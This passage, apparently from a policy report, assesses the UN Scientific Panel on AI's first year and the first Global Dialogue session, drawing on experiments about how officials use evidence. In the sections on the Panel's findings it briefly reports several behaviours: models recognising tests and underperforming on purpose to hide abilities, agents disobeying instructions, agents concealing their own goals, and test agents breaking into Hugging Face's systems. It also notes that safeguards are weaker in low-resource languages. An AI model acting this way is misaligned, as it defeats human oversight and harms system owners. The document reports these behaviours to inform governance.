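The German and Australian players could all exchange proposals and pledges, so these experiments don't separate the effect of talking from the effect of knowing. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues that isolated the effect of talking. Its software made three players in each group contribute heavily in the first three rounds while the other three kept their money. Without communication, groups usually kept to this unequal pattern. When players could make non-binding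 pledges, the richer ones offered to compensate the poorer ones, and far more groups avoided disaster. This is good evidence for meetings, but everyone in the game knew the threshold.

Diplomacy differs from these games in ways that could make cooperation easier or harder. Governments meet for decades and can reward or punish one another over other matters, which should make cooperation easier. But they have very unequal power, answer to voters or ruling parties, and can hide what they do, whereas the players saw exact figures for everyone's contributions. The players also had no reason to doubt the experimenter's statement about the threshold, but a government might suspect that a panel's estimate favours a rival, or might never read it.

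### Mayors and a letter to taxpayers

The best evidence on whether officials act on research comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) worked with a national association of municipalities at its convention for newly elected mayors. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies of a simple policy, sending taxpayers letters reminding them to pay. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited called the municipalities 15 to 24 months later.

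Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32 per cent were sending reminders. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by about 10 percentage points, though the margin of error runs from roughly zero to 21. Only 38 per cent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised the probability by only about 4 points on average.

The session also gave mayors and the tax officials who worked for them more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that the findings spread inside the municipal governments. These results don't prove that the evidence itself persuaded anyone. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed, and that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

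That possibility matters for the UN Scientific Panel because its mandate is non-prescriptive. The Brazilian instructor showed mayors a sample letter and explained which sentences made people pay. The Panel could report the evidence on each sentence, but supplying a ready-made letter would come close to giving advice.

The policy was also very easy to adopt. Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and offend few people, and a mayor who sends them benefits regardless of what neighbouring mayors do. Delaying a powerful AI model, by contrast, gives others a chance to free-ride. The trial shows that lack of information can keep officials from adopting a policy they would otherwise want, but it is weak evidence about policies they have reasons to avoid.

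### How officials weigh evidence

Hjort and colleagues also ran an experiment on beliefs with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores and then learned the result of a real study. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave more weight to larger studies, and they were as willing to accept bad news about the programme as good news.

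Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21 per cent were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers and staff of development organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a school programme, saw hypothetical results, and then assigned the probabilities again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

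Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. Compared with someone who combined the same starting beliefs and evidence correctly, they could end up expecting an effect almost 10 per cent larger, with a range of uncertainty 31 per cent narrower. Researchers showed much the same biases as policymakers, but policymakers began with higher and more confident expectations, even though they said they knew less about the programmes.

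Neglect of uncertainty complicates the theory of thresholds, in which cooperation between states depends on how wide the range of uncertainty about the threshold is. Officials who overlook that width might not respond when a panel narrows the range. They might instead treat a rough estimate as a firm line and cooperate to avoid crossing it, with too little margin for error. The school experiment can't show which is more likely, because participants made private judgments and had nobody to cooperate with.

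In at least one experiment, published by Valentina Bosetti and colleagues in 2017, policymakers and negotiators at the 2015 Paris climate conference forecast global temperatures in 2100 before and after seeing a summary of climate models. They gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. European business students who started from similar beliefs moved further towards the models. Negotiators moved more when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the overall range. Experiments on students may therefore overstate how much scientific reports persuade diplomats, as this one would have if it had tested only students.

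Officials also care about where evidence comes from. *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions* (Vivalt, Coville and KC, 2024) reports a choice experiment in which policymakers picked between programmes meant to raise school enrolment. They would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme, and 6.4 points smaller if the evidence came from their own country. Both figures are larger than the full effect of most such programmes. Nakajima (2021) found that American education officials likewise preferred studies from places similar to their own. They also preferred larger studies, but did not prefer experiments to observational research.

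A global panel is at a disadvantage here because much of the evidence on AI comes from a few rich countries. Members from many regions may help, especially if they explain the findings at home, where they count as local experts. The panel must also judge the quality of studies itself, because officials may not.

Some of these habits can be changed. Vivalt and Coville found that participants responded better to precision when they saw the number of people studied instead of a confidence interval. They also cite trials by others in which group discussion, pooled results and training improved officials' use of evidence. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* describes a near-consensus among researchers that policymakers strongly resist changing their beliefs and look for reasons to defend their first choice. The Brazilian results suggest that this view is too pessimistic for subjects on which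 officials have not yet taken a public position, but many governments have already taken one on AI.

### How readers understand "very likely"

The IPCC's system of probability terms defines "very likely" as a probability above 90 per cent. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarises a test of this system with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and gave the probability they thought each one expressed. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

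Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that only 27 per cent of answers in the first group agreed with the IPCC's definitions. The share rose to 40 per cent when the sentence included the numbers. In every sample, people read the terms as less extreme than the IPCC intended, underestimating dangers it considered very likely and overestimating remote ones. Fordham University, where Budescu works, said that most participants took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent.

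An error this large could affect decisions. A reader who takes a 95 per cent chance of disaster for a 70 per cent chance expects about a quarter less damage. Printing the numbers is an unusually easy remedy, and it also made interpretations more alike across languages, but most answers were still wrong. Budescu suspected that participants' own opinions about the climate had influenced their answers, although they were instructed to leave these out.

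Budescu also recommended redefining the IPCC's terms to match ordinary usage. In a reanalysis of Australian and British answers, definitions based on American usage matched about 40 per cent of respondents' interpretations, while the IPCC's own definitions matched 26 per cent.

Two Indian IPCC authors disagreed about whether the panel should change its practice. Shreekant Gupta thought it should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath replied that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing terms and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a phrase don't usually know it. Still, delegates who spend a week on a summary probably understand the terms better than the public does.

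### Believing the scientists without backing a policy

Panels also tell people how much experts agree. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) showed some of 10,527 participants a message that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Before seeing it, participants underestimated this agreement by 12 percentage points on average, and by 21 in the Chinese sample.

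The researchers measured effects in standard deviations, which makes results comparable across questions with different scales. An effect of 0.5 moves an average person above about 69 per cent of those who saw no message, and an effect of 0.1 moves them above about 54 per cent of that group.

| Outcome | Effect of the message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how far scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Own belief that the climate is changing and humans cause it | 0.06 to 0.10 |
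| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

The message's effect shrank at each step from knowing what scientists think to wanting something done. A second version, which added that 88 per cent of the climate experts surveyed consider climate change a crisis, worked no better. An earlier meta-analysis had also found that messages of this general kind did not raise support for public action.

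These results do not prove that consensus is useless. The participants saw one short message, and many already accepted that the climate was changing, which left little room for improvement. They were also volunteers recruited online, 68 per cent of them with university degrees. Većkalov and colleagues found that the message worked better on people who trusted climate scientists less and on those with right-leaning views, which is encouraging for a panel that hopes to reach sceptical governments. But experts are divided on many questions about AI, and a message of consensus on those questions would be false. A panel can honestly report the division, though the experiment does not show how that would affect readers.

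### Where the chain is still untested

These experiments cover each step between a report and cooperation, but no group of participants went through all of them. The Brazilian mayors learned about research and adopted a policy, but they did not have to rely on other mayors. The German students had to rely on one another, but they had no disputed report to interpret. The Paris negotiators revised their forecasts without having to decide anything. Combining these results requires assuming that people who respond well at one step will also respond well at the next, and the consensus experiment gives reason to doubt that assumption.

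The main experiments did not vary the source of the information. The mayors' own association hosted the session, and the experimenter set the threshold in the games. The experiments therefore don't test whether governments trust findings more when they have approved them or when they have had no chance to interfere, which is the main point of dispute over the UN Scientific Panel. Researchers could test this by showing officials in several countries the same finding about AI, attributed at random to independent scientists, a government-approved summary or a national academy.

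Rivalry would be harder to reproduce. A game could come closer to the situation of the leading AI powers by giving one player more to gain from winning a race, or by letting players conceal what they contribute. It still could not reproduce the fear of falling behind a military competitor, or the way a ministry, a legislature and a few large companies together produce a national position. The effect of repeated meetings is also hard to reproduce. The Australian game lasted ten rounds in a single session, whereas diplomats at the Global Dialogue will have a year between meetings, and some will have changed jobs before the next one.

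## The UN Scientific Panel in its first year

Between February and early December 2026, the UN Scientific Panel elected its chairs, published a preliminary report on AI as a whole, and issued briefs on two narrower subjects. The IPCC, by comparison, was founded in 1988 and finished its first assessment in 1990. The Panel's record is too short to show whether it changes what governments do, but it does show how quickly 40 experts with a small, borrowed staff can work and what they give up for that speed.

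### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the UN received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 applicants, about one in 65, with 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, the most that the resolution allows. Besides computer scientists, the members include physicists, doctors, economists, a philosopher and a journalist.

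When the list reached the General Assembly in February, the United States asked for a recorded vote. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegation called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel in general but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) as a core issue.

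The American objection matters more than the lopsided vote suggests because American companies develop many of the most capable AI systems. The US government is best placed to make those companies share information, and it has rejected the panel that would assess that information.

### A report in three months

The members first met on 3 March in New York. They elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also chairs the separate Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. In the four months before the first Global Dialogue, they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to an automatic UN transcript, Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members wrote the text in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran only through May.

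On 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a 58-page preliminary report with 386 references. The UN had earlier described it as the Panel's first annual report. The Panel now promises its first comprehensive report for 2027, in time for the second Dialogue in May.

Its main findings concern the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can reliably test or control:

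- **Testing.** Capabilities are improving quickly, perhaps at an accelerating rate, while evaluation methods lag behind. Some models can recognise a test, and could hide dangerous abilities by performing badly on purpose. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own models.
- **Control.** Nobody can guarantee that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow instructions. There is growing evidence that they sometimes don't.
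- **Concentration.** The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025.
- **Present harms.** An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. Chatbots that flatter and agree with vulnerable users have been linked to deaths.
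- **Benefits.** AI helps most where other services already work. A screening programme for diabetic eye disease in India reached more than 600,000 people and prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it identified.

The Panel also listed questions it could not answer with confidence, including how AI will affect jobs and economic growth. One American study found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect.

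Specialists already knew most of this, since the Panel's task is to review existing research. The group that agreed on it is new, and includes experts from the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. Ressa said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part. But agreement probably made the report more cautious. Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Climate scientists have also tended to understate alarming results, even without governments taking part.

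### Where evidence turns into advice

At the launch, reporters repeatedly asked the co-chairs what governments should do. One asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine powerful models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that doing so would politicise its work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. Ressa argued that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it made no recommendations.

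The report does not always keep to this rule and makes some very general recommendations. It says that AI agents are "a step change that demands action", that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that liability rules must take account of who controls an agent. The Panel followed the rule most strictly when discussing specific institutions, on which governments disagree most.

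This is a reasonable reading of a vague mandate, but the mandate also lets the Panel compare the likely effects of specific options. The preliminary report mostly lists approaches without comparing their likely effects. One reason, which the report acknowledges, is that there is little evidence on how well existing rules and standards work.

### A brief on loss of control

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for AI models, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). On 21 September, the Panel published a brief on the incident, about four to five months after it began and seven to twelve weeks after it ended.

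This is very fast for an international scientific body. The IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, a far larger piece of work, appeared almost three years after governments asked for it. The Panel's response would be too slow for an emergency, when officials might have to act within hours, but such a brief can help governments learn from one incident before the next.

The Panel used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the experts separated what had happened from what more capable agents might do. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. They found that basic cybersecurity failures had contributed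 to what had happened, but were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

The brief also reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage risk through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Here too the experts came close to giving advice. Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's own news service then reported that the Panel had called for stronger safeguards. The co-chairs consider the distinction between reviewing safeguards and giving advice about them essential, but readers may not notice it.

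### A second brief, on capacity

The Panel's latest output is a brief on AI capacity, published in November just before a summit on AI safety in Barbados. *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports the brief's main conclusion that countries don't need to develop the most advanced models to benefit from AI, because they can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones. Well-organised local data is the investment that countries can reuse most, but it currently receives the least money.

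UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the website of a network of UN innovation staff, adds that users can more easily get around a model's safety protections in some languages with little training data. Governments can find such weaknesses by developing tests with native speakers. A small country could act on this advice without waiting for anyone else, much as the Brazilian mayors could send reminder letters.

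According to Xinhua, the Panel said that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". That conclusion needs more caution, because these countries may avoid some risks of deploying advanced systems themselves but remain exposed to risks from systems that others deploy. Bengio had pointed out in July that cyberattacks do not stop at borders.

In July the Panel had listed possible subjects for briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Neither of its first two briefs covered a subject on that list. The Panel evidently changes its plans when events or meetings make another subject more urgent. This keeps its work relevant but delays the subjects it had planned.

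### Staff, money and rules

The preliminary report names 21 people in the Panel's secretariat, including its coordinator, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies. Nine are rapporteurs from various UN bodies, and three from the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. These three take instructions on content from the Panel, which is meant to protect its independence. The secretariat is much larger than the four-person staff that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, but several of its members appear to have other duties.

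The secretariat thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector, and said the Panel could not have done its work without them. It did not state how much each gave or how much of the support was in kind, so the Panel's total budget is unknown. Two members of the secretariat work on fundraising and logistics, which suggests that funding is not secure.

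Little is known about the Panel's internal rules, either. Each member has the legal status of a UN "expert on mission" and has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source. The members describe their report as a "broad consensus" that no individual has to endorse in every detail. But in July, Tucker and colleagues found no explanation of how the Panel settles disagreements, or how many members must agree before it calls something a consensus.

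### How far AI moves between reports

The Panel works quickly by UN standards, but AI changes faster. Its report cites research that measures the software tasks AI agents can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. That length has been doubling every four to seven months.

If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in the year between two reports. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/4), or 8. At these rates, if agents can complete a task that takes a person one working day when one report appears, they will be able to complete tasks that take three to eight working days when the next one does.

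| Age of the evidence | Growth if length doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months, the gap between the first two briefs | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 months, the gap between yearly reports | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 18 months, a plausible delay for a study of jobs | 5.9 times | 23 times |
| 6 years, a short IPCC cycle | About 1,250 times | About 262,000 times |

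The range of four to seven months is rounded. The underlying data show a doubling time of 6.6 months, and of 4.6 months since October 2024, so yearly growth is about 3.5 and 6.1 times, respectively. The six-year figures show only that an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems that developers had long since replaced. They are not a forecast, since no one knows whether the trend will last that long.

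Yearly reports are frequent enough for subjects that change more slowly than the abilities of agents, such as the number of languages that AI systems handle well, the location of data centres and the skills of regulators. An agent that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily more dangerous. One that can work on software for a week may still be unable to do much harm, or it may have become dangerous well before it could work that long. The delay between reports matters most for tests of dangerous abilities and for safeguards designed around what earlier systems could do.

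Publishing more often would only partly reduce the delay between AI developments and the Panel's reports on them. The Panel reviews existing research, and Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years. A report published the day after such a study would still describe the effects of older systems. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so even up-to-date public evidence can miss the most capable systems. Reducing the rest of this delay would require faster research and earlier access to models.

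### What speed costs

The Panel saves much of its time through lighter review. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science drew more than 78,000 comments before publication. In its account of how it wrote the preliminary report, the Panel mentions no outside review and says it will consult external experts more widely later. It released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

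The Panel's report contains at least one easily found mistake that a reviewer might have caught. It says that well-designed AI tools improved learning when teachers were well prepared, but the only source it cites is a 2017 study of a programme that gave laptops to children, which can't show what AI tools do. The claim may still be true, and one poor citation among 386 does not discredit the report, but a government that dislikes the Panel's conclusions will look for such mistakes. Slow review can also miss mistakes, as the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers showed.

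The Panel could make quick work safer without needing a plenary of governments. It could state how confident it is in each finding, as the IPCC does, give a few outside specialists a week to review short drafts, and correct errors openly after publication.

### Who pays the experts, and who chooses the evidence

Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and adds that some of those companies have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. It makes sense to include people from industry because they know how companies build and test AI systems. The four members make up only a tenth of the Panel, and the report shows no obvious sign of favouring their employers. It criticises the concentration of power in a few firms and describes assurance of safety as largely dependent on "developer goodwill". But readers cannot tell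 whether anyone softened or left out a finding, because the Panel has not published members' declarations of interest.

Tucker and colleagues stress that they have no evidence of undue influence over the Panel. They want the Panel to publish each member's interests and the size and conditions of each donation, and to create a standing committee that can exclude members from subjects in which they have a stake. They also recommend pooling donations and separating the scientific work from the UN digital office, which has its own policy agenda. Publishing the interests and donations would cost little and wouldn't slow the Panel down. They also propose publishing records of the Panel's deliberations, but this might make members less willing to change their minds or admit doubt.

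They also object that the Panel warned against relying on developers' own tests but used benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or organisations close to them. This is only partly fair, because the doubling estimate comes from METR, a research organisation that does not sell AI models, and the benchmark data comes from Epoch AI, another research group. But both study systems that companies have chosen to make available, so the Panel should explain how this could bias the results.

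The claim that the report gives too much space to advanced AI and catastrophe is weaker, because most of the main sections on evidence deal with inequality, local conditions, information and human rights. Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point when they say that the Panel did not explain how it chose its priorities. Without an explanation, readers may suspect that the best-known members set them. The report also shows where studies conflict but not where members disagreed, although the Panel describes documenting scientific disagreements as part of its purpose.

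### Who is missing from the definition

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and being designed to operate with some autonomy. It dropped both references to human choices in 2023. The European Union's AI Act restored the word "designed", but the Panel's definition omits it and does not mention objectives.

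Salvaggio fears that policymakers who adopt this definition will focus on what a system does and forget who built it to do that. For example, if an agent breaks into a computer, a regulator could ask either why the agent chose to do it or which company trained it, gave it access and failed to supervise it. The second question leads more directly to someone who can be held responsible.

The rest of the report answers much of this criticism. It states that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and that design choices determine how persuasive AI systems are. Salvaggio acknowledges a similar passage. But people can reuse a definition without the text around it, as European lawmakers did when they drew on the OECD's. Adding a few words about developers and the goals they set would remove the problem without denying that agents can behave in ways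 nobody intended.

Salvaggio also argues that warnings about AI's extraordinary power serve as free advertising for the companies that sell it. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the warnings are correct.

### Laboratories the Panel cannot enter

The Panel's lack of access to companies' private data is harder to fix. Its report states that even government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Members who work for AI companies may know more, but they probably aren't free to disclose it. If the Panel investigated an incident like the one at Hugging Face, it couldn't demand records or question staff.

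Ressa suggested giving independent evaluators and official statisticians access to company data in a way that protects users' privacy. The Panel cannot arrange this itself, but governments could require it in their own countries, and the Panel could then use what the evaluators published. Meanwhile, the Panel can at least name the missing data that would settle important questions, so that a company's refusal to provide it is visible.

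### Independence from governments and its price

Bengio gave the strongest reply to those who want governments to approve the Panel's reports. Asked at the launch about the comparison with the IPCC, he said that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. One example was the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summaries. People who had seen it had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

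Oweke warns, on the other hand, that scientists who are completely cut off from governments may produce findings that governments can't use. Ministers can also more easily ignore a report they never approved. But approval offers limited protection, as the dispute over whether to "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5 °C report showed.

The Panel has other ways to find out what governments need. When the co-chairs met member states in New York on 19 June, many asked about unequal access to AI and dependence on foreign systems. The November brief dealt with these concerns and with the capacity-building that China had asked for in February. This overlap shows that a panel without a plenary can still choose subjects that matter to governments, though it doesn't prove that the Panel was responding to them. Language is a more basic obstacle for the Panel's readers. The web page for its *Preliminary Report* offers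 the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

### Has any government used the report?

No well-documented case has yet emerged of a government changing a policy because of the Panel's work. That is unsurprising five months after a preliminary report, and it does not mean the Panel has failed. The most dramatic government action of the period came too early for the Panel to have influenced it. Tucker and colleagues describe how, in June, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. According to a reporter at the launch, the government lifted the restriction the night before the Panel published its report.

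Citations of the Panel's report will be easier to find than evidence of its influence, but a citation does not necessarily show that the report changed anyone's position. Resolution 79/325 puts a presentation of the report on the agenda of every Global Dialogue, so delegates will naturally mention it there. They can quote the passage on catastrophic risk to support controls they already wanted, or the passage on unequal access to support a funding request they had already made. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "we can no longer say we did not know", but removing that excuse does not necessarily give anyone a new reason to act.

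As with the IPCC, the Panel's influence would be clearest where a government changed its plans without another strong reason. Suppose several countries start requiring AI developers to report serious incidents and cite the September brief. In the European Union, this would be weak evidence of influence, because the AI Act already requires such reports for high-risk systems. The evidence would be stronger in a country that had no plans for such a rule before September, especially if officials there had used the Panel's comparison with aviation or medicine to draft it.

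## The UN Global Dialogue in its first cycle

The first session of the Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the only guaranteed audience for the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report. Delegates heard the findings and gave their own views but did not negotiate a text. Two months later the co-chairs published a summary that no government had to approve. The second session, in May 2027, will be harder because governments are supposed to agree on something.

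### Preparing for Geneva

The President of the General Assembly launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired the first session. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, interprets the choice of two small countries as an effort to shift attention away from the Western governments that have usually dominated such forums.

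Governments, organisations and individuals sent in 1,532 written submissions by the 30 April 2026 deadline. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of structured consultations in which governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The split isn't surprising, since most countries buy advanced AI from abroad, and a ministry without computing power or trained regulators has more immediate problems than the behaviour of the next model. In Geneva, Indonesia's communications minister summed up this position as "capacity before compliance". The two aims partly overlap, since a regulator needs trained staff to test a model for safety, but they compete for money and meeting time. We can also infer little from the ranking about what the few governments with leading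 AI developers would accept.

The co-chairs grouped the resolution's seven themes into four discussions, on the opportunities and effects of AI, on AI divides, on safe AI and compatible rules, and on human rights and oversight.

### Two days of short speeches

The co-chairs' summary puts attendance at more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other accounts give more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The summary's figures are safer because the higher ones may count registrations. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told the opening session that more than 4,000 people had registered. If 163 is right, at least 30 of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation.

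Six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers attended the Dialogue. Some participants from developing countries needed help with travel, and that help depended on voluntary contributions. The United Nations lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry.

The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, had warned in January 2026 in its *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* that the session "cannot be reduced to two days of scripted national statements". The government segments consisted largely of such statements. Ministers had three minutes each, and their microphones switched off automatically when time ran out. The foreign minister of the Republic of the Congo was cut off this way before finishing a speech, according to the automatic transcript of the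 first day, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Many speakers spent their time on national achievements, such as the share of public services that Kazakhstan offers online.

The rest of the programme allowed more exchange. A government and a non-government representative jointly led each of the four thematic discussions, and participants from outside government could speak in a plenary session. A few ministers also made specific proposals in their three minutes. Chile suggested an international network of sandboxes, in which developers try out AI systems under common rules, and Cambodia asked governments to share what they learn from monitoring incidents.

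### What delegates did with the Panel's report

Bengio, Ressa and the leaders of the Panel's seven working groups presented the preliminary report to the Dialogue on the first morning. They recommended no policies and ended with the words "Please act". The organisers then went straight to the national statements, so delegates had no chance to question the scientists in that session.

The report also came too late to influence what governments discussed. The Panel published it five days before the meeting, and the deadline for the submissions that helped set the agenda had passed two months earlier.

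Governments mostly cited findings that supported their existing positions. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the report confirmed many concerns that developing countries had raised, particularly about the concentration of computing power, data and expertise. Spain's digital minister concluded from it that governments had very little time left to act. The European Union said the preliminary findings had already contributed to the discussion. In the transcripts, the American and Chinese speakers don't mention the Panel.

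Tanner and colleagues' account of a discussion among policy experts later in July is more favourable. Several participants thought the report had widened the UN's discussion of AI beyond capacity-building to include safety and security. If so, the Panel has influenced the agenda, which is also where the IPCC has had its clearest effect. But the experts spoke anonymously and gave only their impressions, and no government is known to have changed its position in Geneva because of the report.

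### What the main powers and blocs wanted

Many other countries sent ministers, but the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Strickland's speech, recorded in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, was mainly about spreading AI quickly. Strickland argued that companies, unlike governments, know the state and direction of AI development, so voluntary cooperation with industry is "the only AI security approach agile enough" to deal with new problems without stifling innovation. Strickland also offered American technology to partner countries and presented this as an occasion for bilateral diplomacy. The transcript, which breaks off mid-sentence, contains no proposal for the UN.

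Strickland was right that companies know far more about AI than governments do, as the Panel had also found. But this is also an argument for compulsory disclosure, because a government that learns only what companies volunteer can't easily tell when voluntary cooperation is failing.

Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the European Union and defended its binding rules, which vary with the risk of each use of AI. He offered to share Europe's experience and stressed the need for independent evidence. Although the EU has more experience regulating AI than any other government side, it asked only that the Dialogue make a lasting commitment to the principle that technology must serve all of humanity.

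The Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost a development issue". They wanted capacity-building to become a permanent part of international cooperation, with technology transfer and new forms of voluntary financing. They also wanted the Dialogue to go beyond exchanging views and help put plans into practice.

China's industry minister supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance and promoted Chinese open-source models as a way to lower costs for everyone. The minister also praised a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building. Zambia, speaking for that group, urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law, probably referring to American restrictions on technology exports.

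Some governments wanted more than any of these. Luxembourg's prime minister said that states must be ready to set binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and Eswatini's prime minister asked for auditable rules. Algeria called for a global agreement. Bahrain announced that it was leading exploratory work for a study of a global AI treaty. None of these four countries is home to a leading AI developer, so they would give up little under such rules and have little power to bring them about.

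### What the statements left out

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, examined the national statements for a shared understanding of the problem and found none based on human rights. It found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the Group of 77 and China, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay, however, explicitly based their approach on international human rights law.

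Uruguay mentioned human rights when speaking for itself, but not when speaking for a bloc of more than 130 countries. Blocs tend to leave out what their members disagree about, and a worldwide text is likely to leave out even more.

Ayalew and colleagues also found very little in the statements about where governments could work to keep AI development from endangering peace or security. This is partly because the Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses. But a civilian AI system can break into a power grid or a bank, and the mandate did not prevent ministers from asking who should deal with that. A few speakers did raise the gravest dangers. Secretary-General Guterres called for a ban on weapons that kill without human control, and Georgia's president spoke of existential risks.

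The scholars saw the most promise in another recurring theme, universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. This theme fits the UN's development work, and they thought it could lead to actual commitments. Acting on it would help many countries use and regulate AI, but would not restrain the developers of the most powerful systems. So far, governments have discussed only voluntary funding.

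### A summary that commits nobody

The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four "areas of emerging convergence", which roughly match the four thematic discussions. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the wording of these areas.

| Discussion in Geneva | Closest area of convergence |
|---|---|
| Opportunities and effects of AI | AI holds great promise if people weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access |
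| AI divides | Countries need investment, cooperation and access to technology to overcome persistent gaps |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatible rules | No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate |
| Human rights, transparency and oversight | Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system |

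Safety (third row) had been the top priority for most groups outside government, yet none of the four areas mentions testing advanced models or keeping them under human control. Only a call for cooperation and compatible approaches remains from that discussion. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which covers most of what governments would have to settle to act together.

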